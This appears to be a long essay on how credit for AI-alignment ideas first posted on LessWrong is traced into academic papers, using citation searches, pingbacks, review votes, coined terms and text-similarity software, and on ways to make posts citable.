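Researchers in other fields have used similar searches on a larger scale. In June 2017, Arrebola searched Scopus reference lists for the web address of LSE's blogs and found more than 800 journal articles and books that cited them. The Impact Blog, which covers academic research and its influence, had more than 200 citations. Two politics blogs with about as many readers had fewer, possibly because researchers in some subjects are more willing to cite blogs. A post's popularity may therefore be a poor guide to how often papers cite it.

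Those citations were spread over many posts. Even a post about how academics use Twitter, which Arrebola singles out as repeatedly cited, had only six citations. The search would also have missed references without a web address, so the figures are minimums. Editors select and revise the posts on LSE's blogs, which may make academics more comfortable citing them than a pseudonymous post on LessWrong.

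Kousha, Thelwall and Bickley (2022), in *The high scholarly value of grey literature before and during Covid-19*, searched Scopus for journal articles that cited any of 17 large websites, including those of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations and the BBC. The searches, run on 13 October 2021, covered articles published since 2005. The share of articles citing each site grew over time for almost all 17, and by 2021 about one article in 31 cited the WHO's site.

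They used shares because Scopus was growing. For example, 35,599 articles cited the European Union's website in 2020 and 34,475 did in the first ten months of 2021, but the share of articles citing it rose from 1.4% to 1.6%. Yearly counts for a LessWrong post need the same adjustment, because the number of machine learning papers has grown greatly since 2020.

Kousha and colleagues also examined the 20 pages from each site that Covid-19 articles cited most. Except on the United Nations' site, these were mainly statistics, news and guidance rather than traditional reports. The WHO's Covid-19 dashboard was the most cited page overall, with 3,427 citations. Authors presumably cited it for facts, whereas someone who cites nostalgebraist's post is usually crediting a method. The study is therefore good evidence that journals accept references to web pages, but weaker evidence about how often authors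 credit ideas they found online.

Another approach is to go through reference lists directly. *Grey literature citations in top nursing journals* (Woods, Phillips and Dudash, 2020) analysed all 52,116 citations in articles that six journals published in 2011. Grey literature accounted for 10.4% of them, and more than half of those were to government publications. Going through reference lists takes far more work per article than an address search, but it can include references that give no address.

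These methods should cover more types of publication when they are adapted to alignment. Kousha and colleagues counted only journal articles, which was reasonable for medicine and public policy. The same filter would exclude most of the papers likely to cite the logit lens post, because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and on arXiv.

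## Deciding who gets credit for an idea

Kao and colleagues described the logit lens method seven months before nostalgebraist did, but that doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. A person can have a claim to credit for

- stating an idea first
- giving it a form that other people can use
- showing that it holds.

For the logit lens, each kind of credit goes to different people. Kao and colleagues have the best claim to stating the method first. Nostalgebraist has the best claim to making it usable, by giving it a name and a notebook that readers could run. The tuned lens paper has some claim to the third kind of credit, because it compared the logit lens with its own refinement on several models.

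Citation counts don't separate proposing an idea from measuring its effect, because each citation adds one to the total whatever the reason for it. Suppose tern's invented post on sandcastle objectives has 30 citations, and a later paper that measures the effect has 120. The paper looks four times as important. But reading the citing works might show that more of them credit the post with proposing the idea, 25 compared with 10 for the paper, and that the paper's other 110 citations are for its measurements.

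Sorting citations by purpose takes judgement, and experts often disagree. In *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six AI researchers to judge a sample of 510 citations from machine learning papers. The six decided whether each paper had used the cited work directly, for instance as a baseline in its experiments, and rated how central the work was from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.49 on the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They weren't asked who had stated an idea first, which would probably be even harder to judge because it requires knowing the older literature.

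### Conference rules on unrefereed work

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML each give authors or reviewers some guidance on citing earlier work, but none of that guidance mentions blog posts.

ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide is the most lenient about unrefereed work. ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their results with a paper that is only on arXiv, and accepts that they may not know about it. It strongly encourages them to cite the paper if they know about it, but reviewers can't reject a submission because the comparison is missing. Authors could presumably claim the same exemption for a forum post, which has even less formal standing than an arXiv paper.

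The guide also reprints a negative review as a model for reviewers. The reviewer criticised a submission for relying on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected, and called the workshop paper "not work to build upon". The reviewer objected to using a weak paper as evidence that a problem existed. That objection doesn't apply to citing a forum post as the source of an idea, since the post doesn't have to be right, though an author who reads the review might hesitate to cite one at all.

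The NeurIPS (2026) handbook is stricter. It requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced their submission, whether published or only on arXiv. Submissions that closely resemble very recent work get extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit. Read literally, the citation rule covers only papers, but it should also apply to LessWrong posts, because they can influence a submission just as much. The handbook's separate ban on plagiarism isn't limited to papers.

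Anonymous review can also leave forum posts uncited. Reviewers at NeurIPS aren't supposed to know who wrote a submission, so authors may leave out their own earlier preprint of the same work. A researcher who turns a forum post into a NeurIPS paper could reasonably leave out the post for the same reason, and the published paper won't mention it unless the researcher adds it back after acceptance.

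In its 2026 instructions, ICML tells reviewers that authors should cite the earlier work needed to judge a paper's originality and significance. It also describes citing all related work as "difficult and often unnecessary", and asks reviewers to consider whether a missing reference would change the paper's conclusions. By that test, leaving out a forum post will usually be a minor fault, because adding it rarely changes an experiment's result, though it may well change a paper's claim to be first.

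### A complaint about credit, with both sides

A second sample review in ICLR's guide contains a complaint about credit between two academic papers. The submission was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reviewer thought one of its theorems had already appeared in an earlier paper and asked whether the authors were presenting it as new.

In discussing related work, the authors argued that the earlier algorithm handled only the tabular case, where a program stores a separate value for every situation, while theirs went further. The reviewer doubted this because the new theorem seemed to need an assumption almost as restrictive as the tabular one. The reviewer still leaned towards accepting the paper and asked for a clarification.

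The participants in this exchange disagreed about how much the second paper had added, not about which paper came first. A similar complaint about a forum post would be harder to settle, since posts seldom state their assumptions as precisely as a theorem does.

### "Simulators" and the paper on role play

In September 2022 a writer using the pseudonym Janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog essay on the post, earlier writers had spent years debating the safety of imagined designs such as the oracle, an AI that answers questions. Janus argued that language models like GPT were none of these and are better seen as simulators, which can produce many different characters, or "simulacra".

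Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, developed this into a way of talking about chatbots without treating them as people. *Nature* published the paper that year. The preprint, from May, describes a chatbot in two ways. In the simpler description, the chatbot plays a single character. In the other, it keeps many possible characters open at once and narrows them down as the conversation continues, which the paper calls a "superposition of simulacra". The preprint cites Janus twice, both times in support of the second description.

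Shanahan and colleagues explain the second description with the game of 20 questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it gives answers that fit its earlier answers without settling on one object. If the user then asks it to reveal the object and regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well.

The reference list gives the pseudonym, the title, "LessWrong online forum", the exact date and a short address that contains the post's code. Searching for any of these should find the post. The list also includes a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo, which the paper cites on the range of characters in a model's training data. That entry is filed under C, as if the two words were a single name, so software that expects a surname could misread it.

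Shanahan acknowledges a broader debt to Janus in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his research on his website, where he writes that the role-play angle as a whole "draws heavily on a long blogpost entitled 'Simulators'". A reader who looked only at where the citations fall would miss this and credit Janus with just the second description. Counting mentions wouldn't help either, because Ratul and colleagues treat a work as essential if a paper mentions it at least three times, and "Simulators" gets two.

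The paper also has a claim to credit, mainly for making the idea usable. For example, Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to tell whether a chatbot that gives a false answer is making things up or repeating an error from its training. Regenerating the answer should produce a wide variety of replies if the chatbot is making things up, but the replies should barely change if it is repeating an error. They don't report experiments that test this, so credit for showing that it holds is still open.

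Anyone recording this case should check the reference lists in both the preprint and the *Nature* version. Journals sometimes edit references, and a database may match citations only from the published version.

### "Fishing for Magikarp" and the anomalous tokens

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, often using text that differs from the training data. Some tokens may then rarely appear in training, and the model can behave strangely when one appears in its input, for example by producing garbled text. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote on LessWrong about these anomalous tokens, the most famous of which is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

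Land and Bartolo (2024) do cite these posts in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The September 2024 version cites two by Rumbelow and Watkins and one by Martin Fell, all together and only once, as previous work on identifying such tokens. Land and Bartolo then claim, to the best of their knowledge, the first automated methods that find the tokens systematically across many models, which is a much narrower claim than having discovered them.

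The printed entries are harder to match than the one for "Simulators". They list the authors, year and title, followed by "Blog Post", but omit LessWrong and the web address. In both Rumbelow and Watkins entries, a line break put a hyphen inside "SolidGoldMagikarp". A search for the site, the post's code or the exact title could miss them, so the authors' surnames are the safest search terms.

The paper's treatment of the term "glitch tokens" is less clear. Land and Bartolo write that the name is commonly used and cite a 2024 preprint by Geiping and colleagues, but two of the three 2023 posts in their reference list have "glitch token" in the title. They may have cited the preprint only as an example of the term in use, which would be proper. Still, a reader looking for the term's origin could easily mistake the preprint for its source.

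Land and Bartolo also did a good deal that the posts' authors can't take credit for. Their method has three main steps.

1. They examine the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Depending on the model, a suspicious token has numbers close to those of tokens known to be unused, or close to zero.
2. They rank the tokens by this measure and keep the most suspicious 2%.
3. They prompt the model to repeat each of these tokens, and confirm the ones to which it gives a probability below 1%.

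"Fishing for Magikarp" checked its shortlist of likely under-trained tokens on OLMo, a model with public training data. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the shortlist, the top 2%, confirmed 175 of those, or about 92%. Across the models studied, severely under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

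### The argument that posts don't count

In 2022 a writer on the Alignment Forum urged researchers to put more of their work on arXiv. The writer also suspected, but wasn't sure, that someone could add a little to a forum post and then claim the whole idea, because posts might not count as contributions.

Shanahan and colleagues named Janus as the source of the simulator idea, and Land and Bartolo presented the forum posts as previous work. But two papers are too few to show how often papers use ideas from posts without credit. Both sets of posts were also well known, so leaving them out would have been easy to notice. A paper that took an idea from an obscure post without credit wouldn't turn up in a search for papers that cite posts. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to start with a sample of posts, look for later papers that contain the same ideas, and check whether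 those papers cite the posts.

The citation for "glitch tokens" suggests a more likely danger, which is that credit for part of an idea can shift to a later paper even when nobody is trying to claim it. Authors who copy the reference will shift the credit further.

One defence of the present system is that evidence deserves more credit than conjecture, because people can write down guesses quickly and many turn out to be wrong. Land and Bartolo contributed tests on many models, and researchers who need a list of bad tokens should cite them. This defence justifies giving a paper most of the credit for showing that something is true, but not credit for having thought of it.

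Expecting reviewers to search forums would also be unrealistic. According to Ratul and colleagues, NeurIPS accepted 207 papers in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025. They collected more than 150,000 papers from 15 conferences and journals to test whether software could find the works a new paper must cite, and concluded that the problem remains unsolved. Their collection contains no forum posts, so a tool that worked perfectly on it would never suggest "Simulators". NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to try to identify authors, and a reviewer who searched LessWrong for a submission's main idea might find the author's own post.

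These are good excuses for a reviewer, but not for an author who has read the post. Ratul and colleagues point out that knowingly ignoring earlier work can amount to misconduct. Authors know what they have read, so the duty to cite posts has to fall mostly on them.

A harder objection is that a post may be too vague for its author to deserve credit for a later result. If tern had written only that "trained goals might not last", a team that later defined a measure and found the effect in 6 of 20 systems would owe tern very little credit. The team should mention the post if it inspired the work, but the result would be the team's own. If tern had instead described which changes in surroundings cause a system to abandon its goal, the team would have tested tern's prediction and should say so in its paper. The test for dating an idea also applies here, which is whether someone with only the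 post could state the claim or carry out the method.

People can also disagree about credit because they have different views of what a citation is for. If the purpose is to acknowledge influence, authors need to cite only what they have read, which is close to NeurIPS's rule. They should also cite earlier work they learn about afterwards if the purpose is to record priority. Nostalgebraist had apparently never seen Kao and colleagues' paper, and so owed them no citation for influence, but a history of the method needed to mention the paper once a commenter had pointed it out. Authors can satisfy both views by citing the older work and saying they found it later.

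### When an idea becomes common knowledge

Successful ideas can also lose credit by becoming so familiar that people stop citing their sources. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Few physicists, for example, cite Newton when they use his laws of motion. Eventually, some people who use an idea may not realise it has a source to cite.

This can make a citation count fall while an idea is spreading. The table uses invented figures to show how this might happen to tern's post.

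| Year | Papers using the idea | Share citing the post | Citations that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| 2023 | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The number of papers using the idea grows fivefold between 2023 and 2026, but citations to the post fall by more than a third. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that researchers were losing interest.

Forum posts are probably more likely than papers to lose citations as an idea becomes familiar. Before authors stop citing any source for an idea, they often cite a convenient secondary one, such as a survey or a later paper that uses the method. A refereed paper is more convenient to cite than a post, so the post may drop out of reference lists while the idea is still new enough to need a citation.

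Leaving out the source of a familiar idea can be fair. Researchers who use the logit lens as a routine tool may not need to say where it came from, just as they don't need to say who invented averages. They should still name the original source if they discuss the method's origins or claim to improve on it.

### Pseudonymous authors

A writer can receive credit under a pseudonym. If someone uses the same name for years, readers can connect the posts and judge them as one person's work. Calling such a post "anonymous", as Bau Lab's notes do with nostalgebraist's, omits the name readers need to make that connection.

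Some pseudonyms are harder to trace than "nostalgebraist". "Janus" is also a Roman god and a fairly common surname, so a search for it needs the post's title too. Reference software may also be designed for a first name and a surname, and leave a gap or add a false initial when the author's name is a single word.

Pseudonyms can hide self-citations. If the pseudonymous author tern later publishes under a legal name and cites the sandcastle post, a database will treat this as a citation by someone else. The published paper may never reveal the connection, because NeurIPS reviews papers anonymously and asks authors to refer to their own earlier work in the third person. A reader might then mistake tern's own paper for the first sign that other people had adopted the idea.

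Even accurate credit may be of little use to a pseudonymous writer, who has to reveal their identity to list a well-cited post in a job application. If they complain about missing credit, they may have to prove that they control the account. Other people shouldn't try to solve this by working out who the writer is. The right name to cite is the one on the post, unless the author has publicly asked for another.

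### Writing a fair attribution

A fair attribution names each contributor, says what they contributed and cites the version where they did it. For a forum post, that means giving the author's chosen name, the title, the site, the date and the address. "Described" is a safer verb than "introduced" unless someone has searched properly for earlier work. For the anomalous tokens, a paper could put it like this:

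Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described glitch tokens in posts on LessWrong. Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automated way to find them and confirmed that they occur in many models.

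## Using links, votes and recurring terms to trace influence

After finding out who proposed an idea, a tracer needs to find out who took it up. On LessWrong, links between posts, votes on them and the results of a yearly review can help. These records cover forum discussion that citation databases mostly miss, but they don't extend beyond the forum. Following an idea into papers requires a method that works on both posts and papers, such as searching for a coined term or comparing wording.

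### Links and votes

LessWrong launched pingbacks, its automatic log of links between posts, in November 2019 as an experimental feature that users had to switch on. *LW team updates November 2019* describes a pingback as equivalent to "cited by". The early lists were incomplete because the software didn't recognise all the site's older address formats.

Pingbacks suit the way forum authors cite, because a link in the middle of a sentence is enough to create one. But they don't count posts that discuss an idea without linking to its source, or citations in papers and outside blogs.

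A post's karma is its total score from users' votes. LessWrong encourages people to upvote what they want to see more of, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean voters found a post original or correct. Votes from users with more karma also count for more. According to a LessWrong help page by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user and two from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth one point from a new user, six from someone with 1,000 karma and 16 from someone with 500,000.

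### The ranking of posts from 2022

In late 2023 a member of the LessWrong team ranked the posts of 2022 by their pingbacks. The site had no feature for this, so the team member ran a query on its database and published the top 100 in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, hoping that links would reveal "potential hidden gems" for the annual review.

The ranking uses the karma of the linking posts as well as their number. If *Q*(*w*) is the set of posts that link to post *w*, and *k*(*q*) is the karma of a linking post *q*, the two measures are

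$$P(w) = |Q(w)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad K(w) = \sum_{q \in Q(w)} k(q)$$

Links, votes and recurring terms can rank the same posts differently. The table compares Janus's "Simulators" with a post by Nate Soares on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up.

| Measure | "Simulators" | "Sharp left turn" |
|---|---|---|
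| The post's own karma | 612 | 273 |
| Pingbacks | 127 | 96 |
| Average karma of the linking posts | 61 | 80 |
| Total karma of the linking posts | 7,699 | 7,704 |

"Simulators" has 31 more pingbacks than Soares's post, but Soares's post has a higher weighted total because the posts that link to it are more popular on average. The lead is only five points. One new strong upvote from a user with 1,000 karma, on a post that links to "Simulators" but not to Soares's post, would reverse it, so it would be unwise to conclude anything from their weighted order.

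A post's karma is a poor guide to how many links it attracts. Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" had 862 karma and 27 pingbacks, while "How likely is deceptive alignment?" had 101 karma and 47 pingbacks. "It's Probably Not Lithium", a post about the causes of obesity, had 441 karma and only five pingbacks. Links are more useful than votes for tracing an idea because a researcher can open each linking post and see how its author used the idea.

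A commenter on the ranking suggested adapting PageRank, Google's original method for ranking websites, which gives more weight to links from pages that many others link to. That would make the ranking depend less on votes, but it would still cover only one forum.

### The annual review

LessWrong's annual review asks users to judge posts again in December of the year after they appeared. By then even the newest are about 11 months old, and some of the excitement has worn off. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024 posts, describes three phases.

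1. Users vote on posts they consider important. A post with at least two positive votes goes through to the next phase.
2. For a month, users write reviews of the surviving posts. A post needs at least one review to continue.
3. Users vote again, after the site has shown them the reviews.

Strong support costs disproportionately more. A vote of strength 1 costs one point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

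$$c(v) = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}$$

With 500 points to spend, a user can give the top vote to 11 posts or a vote of strength 4 to 50.

According to *Voting results for the 2024 review*, users nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts. Of these, 196 received a review and a positive vote total, and the team chose to display 50. Only 363 people voted. The team multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote, so a vote from one of the site's most established users could count 16 times as much as a newcomer's.

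The written reviews may be more useful than the scores for tracing influence. Reviewers are asked in the announcement to be specific, for example by saying that they sent a post to about seven people and it helped them understand something. Such accounts are weak evidence because they rely on memory, but they can reveal influence that never produced a link or a citation.

Some users doubted that the review could expose bad ideas. One argued that the review doesn't try to prove posts wrong and proposed a separate one for popular posts that turned out to be false or confused. Another pointed out that a critical review can qualify a post for the final vote, which discourages critics from writing one. A defender replied that anyone can find popular but poorly regarded posts by comparing karma with the review results. That comparison works only if enough sceptics vote.

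The review can also mislead someone trying to find out when an idea first appeared. Users can nominate texts from other websites by importing them, and one user who did this found that LessWrong had recorded the date of the import rather than the original publication date. The team corrected it by hand.

The review ranked the posts of 2022 in yet another order. RobertM (2023) reported in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* that users had nominated 339 posts, and listed the leaders by preliminary votes. "Simulators" came third and Christiano's post fourth, while the post on the sharp left turn was not in the top seven. Christiano's post had far fewer pingbacks than either of the other two.

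### Attention inside one community

Regular authors have an advantage in pingback counts because they can link to their own posts. One commenter on the 2022 ranking joked that his posts would probably all disappear if the team excluded such links. In a version of the count with slightly higher totals, only five of the 128 pingbacks to "Simulators" came from Janus's own posts. But Steven Byrnes made 28 of the 37 pingbacks to an instalment of his series on brain-like AI, and David Gross made all 28 pingbacks to his "Notes on Resolve".

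The team member who made the ranking defended counting self-links, arguing that popular follow-up work is a good sign about the original post. That is reasonable for judging whether a line of research was productive, but a measure of uptake by other people should exclude self-links.

Posts from busier years also have an advantage, because more authors can link to a new post and more users can vote on it. LessWrong's first review covered about 1,500 posts from 2018, roughly a third as many as the review for 2024. Older posts have had longer to collect links, which partly offsets this advantage, but comparing posts from the same year is still safer.

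A link from a critic counts as much as a link from a supporter, so controversy also raises a post's score. Christiano wrote "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" partly as a response to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", which ranked first with 12,484 points. A link from Christiano's post would account for 862 of those points, or about 7%, even though his post disagrees extensively with Yudkowsky.

Weighted votes may strengthen the views that active users already hold. On the EA Forum, which also weights votes, *Revisiting the karma system* argues that the users with the most karma tend to be the most committed members, so giving them stronger votes multiplies any existing groupthink. *Forum karma overrates some posts* suggests counting votes on community topics at two-thirds of their normal value, so that a vote worth six points would add four. The weighting may matter less in LessWrong's review,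 however. When the team compared users with at least 1,000 karma to all voters in the second year, it found no major differences among the leading posts.

People also join the AI safety community through the forums, and newcomers may link to a well-known post because they think readers expect it. A high pingback count can therefore show that a post is part of the community's shared background without showing that anyone has built on it.

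Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which appears to date from late 2025, argues more broadly that AI safety researchers have built a fast, close-knit system for sharing work that reduces outside scrutiny. It reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Nostalgebraist offers a mild example, having apparently repeated Kao and colleagues' technique without knowing of it. Pingbacks can't reveal this kind of repetition, because no link connects the two texts.

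The article also cites David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, on why researchers outside universities often don't publish at academic conferences. One reason they gave him was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. In such a group, an idea can spread through conversation and leave few links or citations.

Commenters on Transformer disputed the criticism. One thought it was "a few years out of date" because training programmes now recruit well beyond the original community. Another said that most scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve academics. They gave no figures for conference publication, but the rapid growth in safety papers since 2022 fits their account. If they are right, pingbacks are a better guide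 to influence in 2018 or 2022 than to influence today, because a growing share of the people who might use an idea never post on the forum.

### Following a coined term

A distinctive term can link forum posts to papers that don't cite them. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) uses catchphrases associated with discoveries to find papers that clearly credit a discovery without citing the publication behind it. For influential discoveries, these uncited mentions outnumber formal citations.

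To see when a term moved from a forum into papers, a tracer can calculate its share of each year's texts:

$$f_y = \frac{n_y}{N_y}$$

Here *n*<sub>*y*</sub> is the number of texts from year *y* that contain the term, and *N*<sub>*y*</sub> is the number searched. The calculation needs separate totals for posts and papers. The table shows this for tern's "sandcastle objectives", using invented figures.

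| Year | Forum posts using the term | Share of posts | Papers using the term | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.40% | 0 of 20,000 | 0% |
| 2021 | 30 of 2,000 | 1.50% | 30 of 30,000 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 40 of 4,000 | 1.00% | 120 of 50,000 | 0.24% |
| 2025 | 20 of 5,000 | 0.40% | 400 of 80,000 | 0.50% |

The share of forum posts using the term peaked in 2021. The number of posts peaked in 2023, but only because the forum had grown. The term then became more common in papers as forum users lost interest, as one would expect if it had spread from the forum to papers. This doesn't prove that the researchers who wrote the 400 papers in 2025 had read tern's post, since most could have learned the term from earlier papers.

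The method fails when people rename an idea. A search for "mesa-optimisation" misses the earlier discussions of "optimization daemons". A list of synonyms helps, but it can easily become too broad. Roytburg and Miller put "red teaming", "adversarial testing" and plain "testing" in one group of keywords for safety evaluations. That made sense for surveying a whole field, but "testing" would be useless for tracing a single idea.

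Counting uses of a term can overstate a post's influence when the post borrowed the term. Janus's post "Mysteries of mode collapse" is about language models that give oddly repetitive answers, but researchers had already used "mode collapse" for image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. Many papers that contain the term therefore have nothing to do with the post.

A term's meaning can also change over time. In many recent papers, "alignment" means training a chatbot to follow instructions and match users' preferences, which is narrower than the problem early forum authors had in mind. A chart of the word's frequency would combine the two meanings. Reading a sample of papers from each year corrects for this. If 30 of 50 papers sampled from 2025 used "sandcastle objectives" in tern's sense, the estimate for that year would fall from 400 papers to about 240, or 0.3% of the total.

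*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) treats recurring terms in AI papers as "memes" and uses citations to measure how contagious they are. Its "sticking factor" is based on how many of the papers that cite work containing a term also use the term. A tracer could similarly check what share of the LessWrong posts that link to tern's post also mention sandcastle objectives. This would separate authors who adopted the term from those who linked to the post for another reason.

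### Comparing texts with software

Software can look for ideas that have no fixed name. *Detecting text level intellectual influence with knowledge graph embeddings* (2024) groups most earlier methods into three families. Text reuse methods look for long runs of identical words, so they find quotations but miss paraphrases. Topic models compare the mix of subjects in each document. Methods in the third family look for similar word use, which can reveal a shared style but not necessarily a shared argument. The paper's own approach compares texts as networks of concepts.

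*Tracing the Genealogies of Ideas with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024) turns each sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers designed to represent its meaning. A common way to compare two such lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Software that compares sentences by meaning should give two sentences with nearly the same meaning a score close to 1, even if they share few words. It could connect Kao and colleagues' "probing by output layer" with nostalgebraist's "logit lens", a match that a search for either term would miss. But a high score would not be evidence of influence, because neither text seems to have drawn on the other. The software is best for finding candidates that a person then checks for dates, links and acknowledgements.

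Researchers have also begun to use language models for the whole task of tracing influence. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) surveys attempts to trace paraphrased references, sort citations by what they reveal about a work's impact and summarise how its reception changed.

*Idea Traces* (Snyder and Heer, 2026) presents one of the newest systems, along with ratings from researchers who know the papers involved. The system starts with one paper and collects the works it cites and the works that cite it. A language model then compares the first paper with each of the others and describes what they share and what is new. The software finds a supporting passage in each paper, has the model revise its description to fit, and groups related ideas into a map that runs from older to newer work.

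Ten PhD students tested the system, each on a paper they knew well from their own field. They rated 110 of its descriptions on a seven-point scale. For accuracy, 69% scored at least six and 81% scored at least five. The margin of error on the 69% is about nine percentage points, and probably more because the descriptions came from only ten starting papers. The students also listed the main ideas in their papers, and they thought the system captured 52% of these well.

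Some descriptions failed because they were worded broadly enough to cover both papers. In one, the system wrote that two papers addressed harms from language models through "downstream mitigation" instead of relying only on changes during initial training. The student rated this five for accuracy but one for coherence. Snyder and Heer thought "addressed" was too vague, since it could mean that the papers offered solutions or only discussed them. Someone tracing influence needs to know which, because it affects who gets credit.

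The 69% measures whether descriptions were accurate, not how often the system found where an idea began. By default, the system follows citations for only one step, and a forum post won't appear in the map if the paper doesn't cite it. Users can add other documents by hand, which could include a LessWrong post saved as a PDF, and the system arranges them by date. None of these studies tested how well software traces ideas from alignment posts to papers.

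A language model's instructions can add further errors. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) prompts a model to reconstruct the recent reading behind a paper's main idea. The model is told that most of the works it picks should ideally be less than about three years old, and that classic papers count as background. This may be sensible for learning how researchers come up with new projects, but for a 2026 paper that uses the logit lens, it would steer the model away from the 2020 post and towards a more recent paper. The prompt's wording also specifies papers, which makes the model even less likely to pick a forum post.

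### Reading forum and paper signals together

Pingbacks and citations shouldn't be added together, because they take different amounts of work and come from different groups of people. Suppose one post has 90 pingbacks and five citing papers, while another has 10 pingbacks and 60 citing papers. If a paper counts the same as a pingback, the first post leads by 95 to 70. If a paper counts twice as much, the second leads by 130 to 100. Either total also hides the fact that the first idea mostly stayed on the forum while the second spread elsewhere.

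A tracer who keeps the numbers separate can see what to check next. For the first post, the tracer should search papers for the idea under other names before concluding that academics ignored it. For the second, the acknowledgements and references in the earliest papers may show how their authors found a post that few forum users linked to. If the post's author wrote several of the 60 papers, the tracer should count those separately.

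It also helps to record when each signal first appeared. If the first forum link dates from March and the first citation in a paper from the following January, forum users responded ten months sooner, a difference that total counts of links and citations wouldn't show. Both searches need a stated end date, since a count of pingbacks from 2023 can't be compared fairly with a count of citations from 2026.

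The record for "Simulators" might list 127 pingbacks by late 2023, nearly all from other authors, and separately the 2023 paper on role play, with Shanahan's later acknowledgement that it drew heavily on the post. The pingbacks establish that the post was widely discussed on LessWrong, but the single acknowledgement is much better evidence that the idea changed someone's research.

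## Turning forum posts into records that databases count

Authors can make their posts easier for databases to count. The methods take anywhere from a few minutes to months, and the slower ones usually bring more citations into the databases.

| Route | Extra work | What databases can then count | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reference | Minutes | More of the references that Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science attach to citation-only records | All citations to the post in OpenAlex, which has no record to match |
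| Deposit with a DOI | An hour or so, once there is a PDF | Citations to the deposit | Most citations that give only the forum address |
| arXiv paper | From a few dozen to about 150 hours in the cases below | Citations to the paper, and the paper's own references | Earlier citations to the post |
| Journal or conference paper | The same writing, plus peer review | As for arXiv, with Scopus and Web of Science added if they cover the venue | Earlier citations to the post |

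### A ready-made reference

People who cited the logit lens post gave its author, title and site in several different ways. An author can reduce this variation by printing a reference at the end of a post for others to copy. Most machine learning researchers keep their references in a format called BibTeX, so tern's invented post might end like this:

```
@misc{tern2019sandcastle,
  author       = {{tern}},
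  title        = {Sandcastle objectives},
  year         = {2019},
  howpublished = {LessWrong},
  url          = {the post's full address}
}
```

The double braces tell BibTeX to treat "tern" as a complete name. A first name and surname should go in single braces, or BibTeX will file the entry under the first name. The entry should use the long address that contains the post's code, and the author should avoid changing the post's title later.

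In 2026, LessWrong users were still asking for a tool to generate such references, so for now authors have to write their own. On a personal site, they can also add the page tags that Google Scholar reads.

A standard reference makes Google Scholar less likely to split a post's citations among several entries. It doesn't give OpenAlex a record of the post or change the references in papers already published.

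### A deposit with a permanent identifier

OSF and Zenodo are free repositories that issue DOIs and accept work from people without a university position. Depositing a forum post on Zenodo takes four steps.

1. Save the post as a PDF. Turn the links to other people's work into formal references at the end, so that databases have a reference list to read.
2. Upload the PDF and enter the date of the original post as the publication date. If the author enters the upload date instead, the record will make the idea look newer than it is.
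3. Add the post's address as a related work, so that readers of either version can find the other.
4. Put the DOI in the post and in its ready-made reference.

Making the PDF can be the hardest part. One of LessWrong's developers nearly finished a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, then hit a problem and shelved it. Another user shared a short script that does something similar. Several researchers said they would rather have an editable file in LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning papers use, because they would want to reword a post before calling it a paper.

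Some universities run their own repositories. According to the Stanford Digital Repository, Stanford authors can immediately get a DOI there for preprints that arXiv no longer takes. Zenodo and OSF offer much the same service to everyone, so an author without an institution loses little at this stage.

A deposit lets OpenAlex index the work, but the citation count rises only when people cite the deposit. If 30 papers cite tern's post by its LessWrong address and five cite the deposit, a database that matches only DOIs will report five. Zenodo gives each version of a deposit its own DOI, plus one that covers all versions. Authors should use the general DOI in their ready-made reference, because citations to different versions may be split across records.

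### What it costs to write an arXiv paper

The writer who urged Alignment Forum authors in 2022 to use arXiv suggested that submission could take less than an hour if everything went well. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said it usually took him under 15 minutes. Other commenters found that turning a post into a suitable paper took far longer.

David Manheim described three papers he had worked on. The first began as a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim, Garrabrant and their helpers spent about 100 hours extending the post, writing it in LaTeX, drawing diagrams and editing. Manheim said the paper had seven citations in its first year and 50 more by the time he commented.

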